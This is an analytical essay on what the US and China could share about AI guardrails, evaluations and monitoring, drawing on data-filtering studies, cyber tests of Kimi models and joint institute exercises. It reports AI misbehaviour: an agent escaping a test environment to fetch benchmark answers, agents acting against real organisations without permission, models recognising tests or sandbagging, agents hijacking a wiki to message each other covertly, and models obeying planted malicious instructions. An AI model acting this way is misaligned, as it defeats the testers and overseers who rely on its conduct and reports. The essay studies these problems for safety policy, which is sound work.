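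A developer could also make a tool less reliable by training against it. Bengio and colleagues warn that this may happen to a monitor when developers use its output to train the system it monitors. The Qwen team's use of features to discourage language-switching seems harmless, because anyone can see whether Chinese still appears in an English answer. If a developer did the same with features linked to deception, the features might stop activating while the deception continued. Two countries that shared auditing tools could agree not to use them in training. They would give up little by following this rule, but neither could easily check whether the other was following it.

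## What could countries share about guardrails?

Companies already sell products with guardrails built in, so countries have more to exchange here than on interpretability. But guardrails often fail, and most stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters). This is a serious problem for any US-China project because, as MacCarthy and Schonander point out, almost all of China's models are open.

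Developers usually add the layers in this order:

| Layer | What it stops | What it costs users | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | The model learning dangerous material | Specialists lose useful knowledge | Largely survives for facts, less clearly for skills |
| Refusal training | Requests the model recognises as harmful | Some legitimate questions go unanswered | Users can remove it |
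| Input and output filters | Harmful exchanges the model would have allowed | Some harmless requests get blocked | Gone, unless whoever runs the model adds new ones |
| Limits on accounts and agents | Strangers using risky abilities; agents exceeding their task | Identity checks, exclusion, slower work | Account limits are gone; agents' permissions depend on whoever runs them |

### Filtering what a model learns

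Some of the best evidence on filtering comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological weapons. Their filter began with a keyword search, which let through about 92% of the documents. A small classifier, trained partly on expert-labelled examples, could then judge the rest. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

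To avoid handling real weapons knowledge, the researchers tested for "proxy" knowledge, which is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not measurably drop. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps, while safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred.

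This is encouraging, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and a determined group could use much more computing power. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for example through a search tool. And the models were small. Kimi K3, a recent Chinese open-weight model, has about 400 times as many parameters.

Filtering mainly disadvantages people who need the missing knowledge for good reasons, such as vaccine researchers. A more precise filter helps by removing fewer documents. In the last phase of training, keywords alone removed 9.4% of the documents, and adding the classifier reduced this to 5%. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that the developer of a closed model could give trusted users a separate database of the missing material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*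 (2026) describes another technique, which confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. The developer can then remove that part from the public version and keep a complete version for trusted users.

### The Kimi K3.1 Pro case

Hacking seems much harder to filter out than biology. The Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot had noticed the model getting better at attacking software as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it this. The company traced the improvement to security-related material at two stages of training, removed that material from both, and kept the general coding tasks.

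Moonshot then measured the effect of the cuts on its own test, in which a model has to exploit real software flaws. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the previous model, Kimi K3. The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3 (9.5 of 57.2 percentage points).

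One likely reason is that finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as repairing one, so a model can learn to hack from ordinary code, whereas facts about a particular virus appear in far fewer documents. Moonshot AI also started making its cuts late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of K3, so the cuts presumably did not remove what K3 already knew.

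Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the first outside results in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, an American system that Anthropic keeps under tight control, at hacking. On a small simulated company network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026). Each successful Kimi attack cost about $42. The networks had no human defenders, so a well-protected company might be safe from both models. But Kimi refused none of the tasks, and the testers didn't need to modify it.

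Moonshot's justification is that open models shouldn't extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and the company ranks K3.1 Pro behind closed models in ability that had been public for at least three months. This comparison leaves out the models' guardrails. A slightly weaker model that fulfills a criminal's request is far more useful to them than a stronger closed model that blocks it.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing figures with and without the cuts. When O'Brien and colleagues looked at other leading developers in 2025, several had mentioned filtering their data, but none had said precisely what they removed or how they judged the result.

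### Refusals and filters

Refusal training depends on the model recognising a harmful request, which is hard when a criminal and a hospital's security team ask the same question. If the model refuses both, the hospital loses a useful tool.

Some models hardly ever refuse requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when CAISI and British testers examined it in July 2026. CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, describes a pilot benchmark in which open-weight models that users had modified to remove refusals had almost no guardrails left.

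A related method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its processing of harmful material. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, it could stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which data filtering could not do. But its effect wore off quickly when the model was retrained, even if the retraining had no harmful purpose. Combining the two methods generally worked better than using either alone, though no combination withstood every attack.

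A company can update its filters on inputs and outputs without retraining the model. Claude Fable 5, for example, is a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. The cost in useful answers can be high because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests it would stop 95 harmful ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. (These numbers are invented.)

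Even a filter that usually works can fail against someone persistent. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* gives a 50% success rate for skilled attackers with ten attempts. If every attempt has the same independent chance of success, that chance is 6.7%, rising to 19% over three attempts and 97% over 50. Suspending accounts after a few suspicious requests could therefore help as much as a better filter, provided that the attacker can't open another account.

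### Limits on accounts and agents

Restricting access is probably the most effective layer of protection for a closed model, and the hardest to share with a rival. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave organisations early access to Mythos, which helped them repair their software before attackers could exploit it. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries. MacCarthy and Schonander report that no Chinese institution took part and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a request from a Chinese think tank. The US government later restricted Mythos 5 to approved American users. Such controls are meant to keep out criminals, but they look much like a trade embargo to a Chinese hospital or bank.

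That makes Moonshot's other argument for open weights harder to dismiss. The company says open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. Chinese defenders without access to Mythos may have few alternatives. But as AISI points out, a developer can't take back the weights after publishing them.

Companies can also limit what an AI agent may do. An agent that sorts invoices, for example, doesn't need permission to make payments. Such limits can fail too. In August 2026 Kimi K3 escaped from a closed test environment to find a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin.

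Unlike account controls, limits on agents can still work with an open-weight model, because the organisation running the agent sets them. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* cites British government guidance that, before connecting an agent to real data, an organisation should decide who approves its access and who can stop it. These limits protect honest users from accidents but don't stop a criminal who wants the agent to cause damage.

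### Why one country's safeguards protect the other

Criminals and terrorists can use AI models from other countries. If American companies block requests for help with a cyberattack and a Chinese open-weight model answers them, attackers will use the Chinese model, perhaps against American hospitals. The US government encourages American companies to release open models, and someone could use one of those against China.

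For example, Moonshot reports that its cuts lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but that DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%. An attacker choosing between the two would now pick DeepSeek's, so Moonshot's 9.5-point cut reduced the best available score by only 4.8 points. Deeper cuts to Kimi would not reduce it any further unless DeepSeek also made cuts. Both companies are Chinese, so the problem arises within countries as well as between them.

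This gives each country a reason to want better guardrails in the other, and to help with them where that is easy. It also gives each company an excuse to wait, because strict safeguards may drive away customers while attackers go elsewhere. After the Trump-Xi summit in May 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors.

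American guardrails still give defenders time even when Chinese ones are weaker. AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in offensive cyber skills. Defenders can use those months to repair software if they have access to the stronger models.

The argument applies only to attackers who can't build an advanced model themselves. A government can train a model without guardrails and give it to its own hackers, and neither the US nor China is likely to give up that option. This may make agreement easier, since better guardrails on public models wouldn't weaken either country's cyber forces.

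### What to share and what to keep back

The biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used is a useful model for sharing because its makers separated the material by how dangerous it is. The six hazard categories, which include dual-use virology and bioterrorism, are public, and so are the questions, since they cover only proxy knowledge. Researchers have to apply for access to the documents behind the questions. American and Chinese experts could agree on hazard categories in the same way without sharing anything useful to a weapon-maker.

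**Data filters** are also fairly easy to share. O'Brien and colleagues have published their code and models, and each company could run a common filter on its own computers without revealing its training data. Chinese and American teams could both contribute, because a list of English keywords will miss a document in Chinese. Bengio and colleagues describe data filtering as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after a model is released. Sharing a filter would give a rival little capability, since filtering mostly removes abilities from a model.

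A filter that recognises the most dangerous documents could also help somebody find them. Countries should probably share the method and the broad categories, but keep the most sensitive examples and keywords to themselves. The IDAIS London statement, which Tsinghua AIR published, asks governments to help protect the most worrying pathogen datasets.

Sharing **design principles** carries little risk, and the failures may be as useful as the successes. O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information about biological threats, hoping to make them harder to retrain. It didn't work, and it often raised the models' scores on the real questions. Another laboratory can learn from that result without seeing an unreleased model.

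Details of how to bypass a particular safeguard are much more sensitive. A tester who finds a serious weakness in a rival's model could tell the developer privately and publish only how often the safeguard failed. For an open-weight model, even a private warning may come too late, because the developer can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

### What companies have promised

Companies in both countries have signed voluntary commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a framework explaining how it would identify and manage serious risks, what level of risk it would consider unacceptable, and what it would do if a model reached that level. Later that year, 17 Chinese companies initially signed separate commitments released by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank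 under the industry ministry.

Both sets of commitments cover testing models for dangerous behaviour, among other things. The main difference is that the Chinese companies all signed the same list of promises, while the Seoul signatories each had to write their own framework. Outsiders can hold a company to a specific threshold it has set, but the company can set that threshold wherever it likes.

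Several developers had published frameworks by April 2025, according to Bucknall and colleagues, who thought governments should set criteria for judging the frameworks and make sure companies kept their word. It is hard to tell how much either set of promises has changed developers' behaviour. Concordia AI found that half of the leading Chinese developers had not recently reported safety test results, which is discouraging. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, and later delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The commitments were meant to encourage roughly this behaviour, but commercial or government pressure could also explain the delay.

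In one case, US government orders went well beyond voluntary promises. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from the public in June 2026, three days after releasing it, because the government had restricted foreign access. The government later lifted those restrictions.

A modest next step would be to add Moonshot's comparison to both sets of commitments. Maier suggests that other developers could also be asked to report how a model performs with and without its data cuts. Companies could do this without revealing what they removed.

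### Could the same filters serve censorship?

Guardrail techniques could also be used for political censorship. The filter that O'Brien and colleagues built looks for keywords, then uses a classifier to check whether a document belongs to a forbidden category. If someone replaced the biology terms with the names of dissidents, the same code would remove political history. Refusal training and output filters are just as easy to redirect.

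American officials already worry about political control of Chinese models. CAISI has compared American and Chinese models on a "CCP alignment score", which measures how closely their answers follow the Communist Party's line. An American laboratory that helped improve Chinese guardrails might unintentionally help raise Chinese models' scores.

China had extensive online censorship long before language models, so a basic keyword filter would add very little to it. More durable methods are a greater concern. If a developer removes information about a massacre from an open-weight model's training data, and the model is then hard to retrain on it, foreign users will also struggle to restore it. They could still include a history book in the prompt, and the model could use it, but most people wouldn't know that anything was missing.

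It matters how narrowly the two sides define what they want to remove. Child abuse material and instructions for enhancing a pathogen are fairly clear categories, but "harmful content" and "social stability" are far too broad. The two sides could publish the categories and test each shared filter on political and historical texts to see whether it removes things it shouldn't. A government could still build a separate filter for censorship, but it would have a harder time passing off political filtering as part of a joint safety project.

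## What would joint or parallel evaluations involve?

Every guardrail needs testing. A filter, for example, may remove too much or too little. Bucknall and colleagues rate evaluations among the riskier things to share, but most of that risk comes from a few steps in the process.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose testers want to know whether a model could help someone with little training make a dangerous pathogen. They start by describing the threat: who this person is, what equipment they have, and where they would get stuck without help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) describes threats under three headings: the setting in which somebody uses the model, the source of the threat, and the abilities the model would need.

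To test how much a model could help someone make a pathogen, evaluators can use a harmless task as a substitute. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay that QOSHE republished, suggests "wet-lab proxy studies". Volunteers could do safe laboratory work, some with the model's help and some with only the published literature. The difference between the groups' results would show how much the model helps.

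The testers then try to **draw out the model's best performance**, which researchers call elicitation. A model that fails at first may succeed with clearer instructions, extra software or more attempts. Testers usually also want the model's safeguards switched off.

To illustrate the **scoring** with invented numbers, suppose that 18 of 40 volunteers finish the task with the model and 10 of 40 finish it without. The success rate rises from 25% to 45%, a gain of 20 percentage points. With groups this small, the 95% margin of error is also about 20 points, so the true gain could be close to zero or as high as 40.

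The result means little without a threshold, preferably one set before the test. If the threshold is a gain of 15 points, the model is probably over it, and the decision might be to delay the release or run a larger study. If a Chinese laboratory repeated the study with another 80 volunteers and got the same result, the combined margin of error would fall to about 14 points. Both countries could then be fairly confident that the model helps at least a little. Few laboratories can run such studies on a large scale, which is a good practical reason to test in parallel.

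| Step | What the two sides could share | What each would probably keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Broad dangers and types of attacker | The hardest steps in making a weapon, and ways round them |
| Task | Type of experiment, laboratory safety rules | The exact questions and answers |
| Best performance | Number of attempts, time and tools allowed | Techniques that unlock a dangerous ability |
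| Scoring | Marking rules, margins of error | Answers that contain dangerous details |
| Threshold | The limit and the reasons for it | Very little |
| Decision | Who decides, and on what evidence | Results for unreleased models |

The essay's general rule is to share how to run a test but keep its contents private. Canada's AI safety institute takes a similar view, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institute wants evaluators to publish their aims and methods but withhold both sensitive weapons and cyber datasets and what they learn about bypassing safeguards.

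Even harmless questions can lose their value once they are public, because a developer can train a model on them. If the developer has the questions, a published threshold makes this worse because the developer also knows which score it needs.

Tests of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, suggest that private questions can make a large difference. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek solved 74% of a well-known public set of programming problems and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On CAISI's own unpublished set, they solved 44% and 60%. The private problems may have been harder, so this doesn't prove that DeepSeek trained on the public ones. But V4 matched two-month-old American models on the tests that DeepSeek reported, and only an eight-month-old one on CAISI's tests. CAISI had committed to its set of tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the least flattering ones afterwards.

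CAISI combined the scores using a method psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability *θ*, each question has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is *1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))*. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty will get it right half the time. Opus 4.6 scored about 200 points higher than DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's scale, which means it has three times the odds of solving a given task. If DeepSeek had a 50% chance, Opus would have about 75%.

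The same method could help two countries compare results without sharing their test questions. If American and Chinese testers each ran private tests on several of the same open-weight models, they could use those models' scores to put both tests on a common scale, just as examiners can compare marks from two exams when the same students sit both. This would work only if both tests measured the same ability.

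### What the institutes have done together

Governments have some experience of joint testing, mostly with allies. The American and British AI safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release in December 2024. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* (2024) summarises the findings, and a longer technical report covers the methods, agent design and limits of the results. OpenAI had to give both governments access to an unreleased model, which it would be much less likely to do for Chinese officials.

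The wider network of institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom coordinates it, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The network held its first two joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes one led by Singapore, Japan and Britain that tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

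The third and latest exercise tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on hacking. Every member except the United States took part, though the hacking tests used some American software. The main aim was to learn how to test agents rather than rank the models.

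In Singapore's part, two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, including Mandarin Chinese. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as reading a file that contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money to someone else, or posting a list of tweets that included a password.

The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. An agent could fail without doing anything harmful, because on some of the innocent tasks it also failed if it refused to help or couldn't work the software. About 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in a technical failure. The pass rate therefore combines safety and competence, and two governments could easily quote the same figure to mean different things.

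Marking was difficult too. Two other AI models judged what the agents had done, and human markers then checked the same work. The AI judges disagreed with the humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. In one task, the agent had to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and both AI judges rated this harmless.

The automatic judges were usually too lenient, but in Mandarin Chinese both were stricter than the human markers. If American and Chinese testers used the same automatic judge, an apparent difference between their models might come from the judge. Human markers also disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. The two sides would need to agree on how to treat such cases before testing began.

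Translation caused other errors. The teams translated about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 software tools, and sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool. An agent could then fail because of the translators' mistake.

For the hacking tests, British, European and Australian teams ran two open-weight models on two sets of puzzles and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Changing the instructions or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect. But on the easier set, one model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for 49% of the puzzles, and the other model did so for 57%. Running each puzzle only once would therefore have given a misleading result for many of them.

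The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and has completed its first guide to good practice for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and draw out a model's best performance. China isn't a member, but Chinese laboratories could still follow the parts that suit them.

### Tools that both sides already use

Government-backed testers in the United States, Britain and China have all used Inspect, Britain's framework for running tests. They needed no treaty to do so because Inspect is open source. Britain used it in the third exercise, while Singapore ran its part on Project Moonshot (no relation to the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Shanghai AI Lab used Inspect for its tests of general agent skills in 2025, and CAISI used it for DeepSeek V4.

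Evaluators who use the same software can still produce scores that aren't comparable. On one test of practical tasks, Shanghai AI Lab counted a question as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. A model with an independent 30% chance of solving each question on each attempt would score 30% with one attempt and 83% with five. A short agreement on how many attempts to allow and how to report them would reveal almost nothing and prevent a lot of confusion.

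### How each side has tested the other's models

Shanghai AI Lab's July 2025 report is a good example of parallel testing. The lab tested 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers, including versions of Qwen, DeepSeek, Llama, Claude, Gemini and GPT, in seven risk areas. For each area, it set a red line and a lower yellow line as an early warning.

| Risk area | What the lab found |
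|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical risks | It couldn't rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models were over the yellow line |
| Deception and scheming | Most were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models were over it |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
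| Self-replication | Most were below the yellow line, but some reasoning models were over it |
| Collusion between agents | It gave no overall rating |

The tests didn't show any model crossing a red line, but they couldn't always have detected one that did. For example, the lab said that single short conversations couldn't fully show whether a model was capable of mass manipulation.

In the honesty test, the lab first asked a model neutral questions to establish its beliefs, then pressured it to contradict them. The honesty score is the share of clear answers under pressure that matched those beliefs. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 94%. Both Chinese and American models scored much lower, with DeepSeek-V3 at 45%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash at 49% and OpenAI's GPT-4o at 51%.

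According to the Foreign Affairs essay, the lab's findings on biological and chemical risks and on deception mirror those of leading American developers. This is good evidence that researchers in both countries worry about similar things, but weaker evidence that the findings are right. The lab borrowed several of its tests, and a flaw in a borrowed test would produce the same error in both countries. The honesty test came from the American Center for AI Safety, and some of the hacking puzzles came from Cybench, which the institutes' network also used.

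The lab also seems to have chosen at least one threshold after seeing the results. It proposed a yellow line for models that persuade people more than 60% of the time, "based on our empirical evaluation", and Claude 4 Sonnet scored 63.1%. Rivals would need to agree on such limits before testing, or each could accuse the other of choosing limits that its competitor's model would exceed.

The lab has continued this work in the 2026 version of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which covers five areas and includes harder cyber scenarios and tests of safeguards. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate set of tests built by researchers in Beijing, including the IDAIS signatory Zeng Yi. Staff of Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai have also written the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

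American government tests of Chinese models have been more openly competitive. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 sets of tests. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, the same model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

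These findings are useful to anyone who uses DeepSeek, including people in China. But the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented them as proof that "American AI dominates", and the announcement called China an adversary. Given that framing, a Chinese company could not have fixed the problem without seeming to agree that its work was inferior.

CAISI has published results that favor Chinese models as well as American ones. In 2025 it found DeepSeek more expensive to use than a comparable American model, but in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests. That should make its findings against Chinese models somewhat more credible in Beijing.

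In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, models tried to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code they like, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In the second, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models reached step 28.5 on average.

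The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability. Shanghai AI Lab couldn't do that because it could use such models only through their developers' public services, and it warned that unknown safety layers might have affected its results. Americans can download and freely examine most Chinese models, but Chinese testers can't examine the inner workings of closed American models and have no access to restricted ones such as Mythos 5. A fair exchange would have to deal with this imbalance, perhaps by concentrating on open-weight models from both countries.

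### When companies test each other

Competing companies in the same country have also struggled to agree on cross-testing. OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models in 2025, and early in 2026 they discussed a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试* summarises the terms. The legally binding contract would have let each company query the other's commercial models, but not unreleased ones, and barred it from keeping the other's data.

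Lawyers had begun work on the contract when the companies dropped it, and nobody has made the reasons public. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, suggests three obstacles. The tests would show a competitor where a model breaks. The competitor could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). And if a company released a model after a documented warning from a rival, it could face enormous legal claims. Ehsan writes for investors, and these are plausible guesses rather than reported causes.

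The idea still has support. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI was working with its competitors Anthropic and Google on safety problems.

Distillation would be an even bigger obstacle between the United States and China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) claims in a November report that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. Anyone who believes that will be reluctant to let Chinese testers send an American model hundreds of thousands of questions. Limiting the number of questions would help, but the testers could then find out less.

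### What a clean result proves

Suppose testers try to make a model give dangerous help 300 times, and it never does. If the model fails each trial with probability *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is

*(1 − p)ⁿ*

With a true failure rate of 1%, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So even with 300 clean trials, testers can only say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

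| Trials without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 41 | 7.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A model with a 1% failure rate would answer 10,000 of every million dangerous requests it received. Guaranteeing a rate ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. For a chatbot, the extra trials mostly take computing time, but nobody can run 3,000 wet-lab studies.

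Kimi K3's result, 0 of 41 browser flaws exploited, belongs in the first row. Even if those flaws were a random sample, Kimi might still have been able to exploit up to 7% of all similar flaws. They weren't a random sample, so the uncertainty is larger.

The trials also need to be independent. If testers write 30 questions and ask each one ten times, they get 300 answers but perhaps only 30 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that refuses a question once will probably refuse it again. In the worst case, the limit rises from 1% to 9.5%. If two countries each wrote their own questions, they would avoid much of this problem and could combine their results without sharing the questions.

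Comparisons between models need many trials too. Martin reported scores of three out of ten for Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%, and two out of ten for Mythos 5, with an interval of about 3% to 56%. On those scores alone, the two models' true success rates could be equal or very far apart.

Britain's institute has released a tool, optstop, that keeps a test running where the results are uncertain and stops it once they are precise or stable enough. Rival governments would have to agree on the stopping rule in advance. Otherwise one could stop testing its own model after a run of good results and keep testing the other's until it produced a bad result.

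Even 30,000 clean trials cover only the kinds of requests that testers thought of. An attacker looks for the one that they missed.

### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* documents models that recognise tests and change their behaviour, which would make a clean result much weaker evidence of safety.

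Suppose a model recognises a share *r* of the tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the other tests provide evidence about its normal behaviour, so the limit on its failure rate becomes roughly

*3 / (n × (1 − r))*

If the model recognises 26% of 300 tests, the rate Anthropic's written explanations suggested for Claude on a coding benchmark, the limit rises from 1% to about 1.35%. If it recognises 90%, only 30 tests count and the limit is about 10%. Testers could bring the limit back to 1% by running 3,000 trials. But no number of trials will help if the model recognises every test, and usually nobody knows what *r* is.

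The network's third exercise found some direct evidence that models can recognise a test. In English, Seah and colleagues noticed at least two cases in which the larger model seemed to know that it was in a simulation, and at least five for the smaller one. That is only 1% and 3% of the tasks, but they could count only the cases where an agent revealed this in writing, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

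In one of these cases, an agent created a fake identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising the user to use "such simulations" responsibly. It may have gone ahead because it took the task for an exercise. A model that recognises a test can therefore look either safer or more dangerous than it is. A Chinese company could argue, perhaps correctly, that its model failed an American test only because the test was obviously artificial.

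Shanghai AI Lab studied a related problem called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly to hide what it can do. The researchers told models to aim for a particular low score and checked whether they could hit it. This shows that a model can sandbag when told to, but not how often models do so unprompted, which is what a foreign government would want to know.

More realistic tests are harder for AI models to recognise, but they can also be more dangerous. The network's exercise used imitation websites and bank accounts to avoid hurting anyone, but these helped the models recognise the test. Britain's institute has disclosed that, during a routine hacking test, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. If American testers caused such an incident in China, or Chinese testers in the United States, the victims might mistake it for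 a state cyberattack. Both sides have a strong interest in sharing how to keep tests contained, and doing so would reveal very little about their models.

Models that can recognise tests make it harder for governments to trust each other's results, because a good score could come from a safe model, one that recognised the test, or one that its developer had trained to recognise tests. The House Homeland Security Committee already warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Chinese officials could say the same about American models, which they have less opportunity to look inside. Each government would also need to verify that the model it tested was the one the public uses, which is a separate problem.

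Sheehan thinks governments can learn something useful without trusting each other's scores. If Chinese officials say they take a risk seriously, Americans can't simply believe them, but a detailed conversation often makes it obvious whether the other side has thought about the problem. Asking how they check whether models recognize that they're being tested would be a good way to find out. A team that has run such checks will have examples of models that noticed, and some idea of how many such cases it missed.

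## What could countries share about AI systems in use?

A model that behaves well only when it detects a test may behave differently after release, so someone has to monitor it in use. Monitoring data varies a lot in sensitivity. A yearly count of incidents reveals almost nothing useful to a rival, but the conversations behind the count might contain a patient's medical history or a company's source code.

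### Three kinds of monitoring

**Developers monitor their own systems.** A company that runs a model on its own computers can record what users type, what the model answers and, for an agent, every action it takes. Software flags suspicious exchanges, and staff review some of them. Staff might suspend an account or discover that several accounts belong to the same person. These records are the most detailed of all and the hardest to share outside the company. Bengio and colleagues add that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so the company's own staff may struggle to understand how the oversight works.

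**Authorities collect incident reports.** The company fills in a form explaining what happened, which system was involved, who was harmed and how it plans to respond. A regulator gets a few pages instead of millions of log entries, and can compare cases from different companies. But the company files a report only after it notices the problem.

**Outsiders track models and agents across the internet.** Researchers can trace where a modified copy of an open-weight model came from, or look for signs that many agents are working together. Bengio and colleagues also want ways to identify and authenticate agents, so that people can trace an agent's actions to whoever runs it. Such tracing matters most for open-weight models. Public traces often show that something happened but not who was responsible.

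A case from 2026 shows why the third kind is needed. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, outside researchers discovered this, not OpenAI or the European regulator. The wiki was public, so a Chinese team could have found the posts as easily as an American one. The third kind is probably the easiest of the three to do jointly.

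### Why alarms are a poor measure of misuse

Suppose that a company's users have 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are harmful. The company's monitor catches 95% of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm for only 0.1% of the others. (These numbers are invented.) It finds 95 harmful conversations, but it also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, since 0.1% of 9,999,900 is 9,999.9. The share of alarms that are real is

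*95 / (95 + 10,000) = 0.94%*

If a person took five minutes to check each alarm, the company would need over 100 full-time reviewers. It could instead run a second monitor on the flagged conversations. If that one also caught 95% of the real cases and passed on 1% of the false alarms, reviewers would receive about 90 real cases and 100 false ones. These figures assume that the two monitors make different mistakes, but both might flag a novelist's question about poisons.

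The same arithmetic limits what governments could learn from each other's figures. If misuse doubled to 200 harmful conversations a day, the total number of alarms would rise from about 10,095 to 10,190, an increase of less than 1% that ordinary daily variation would hide. Two countries with the same amount of misuse could also report 10,000 and 95 "detected incidents" if one counted alarms and the other counted confirmed cases. Countries that want to compare figures would have to count confirmed cases and say how many alarms their reviewers checked.

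### Reading a model's written reasoning

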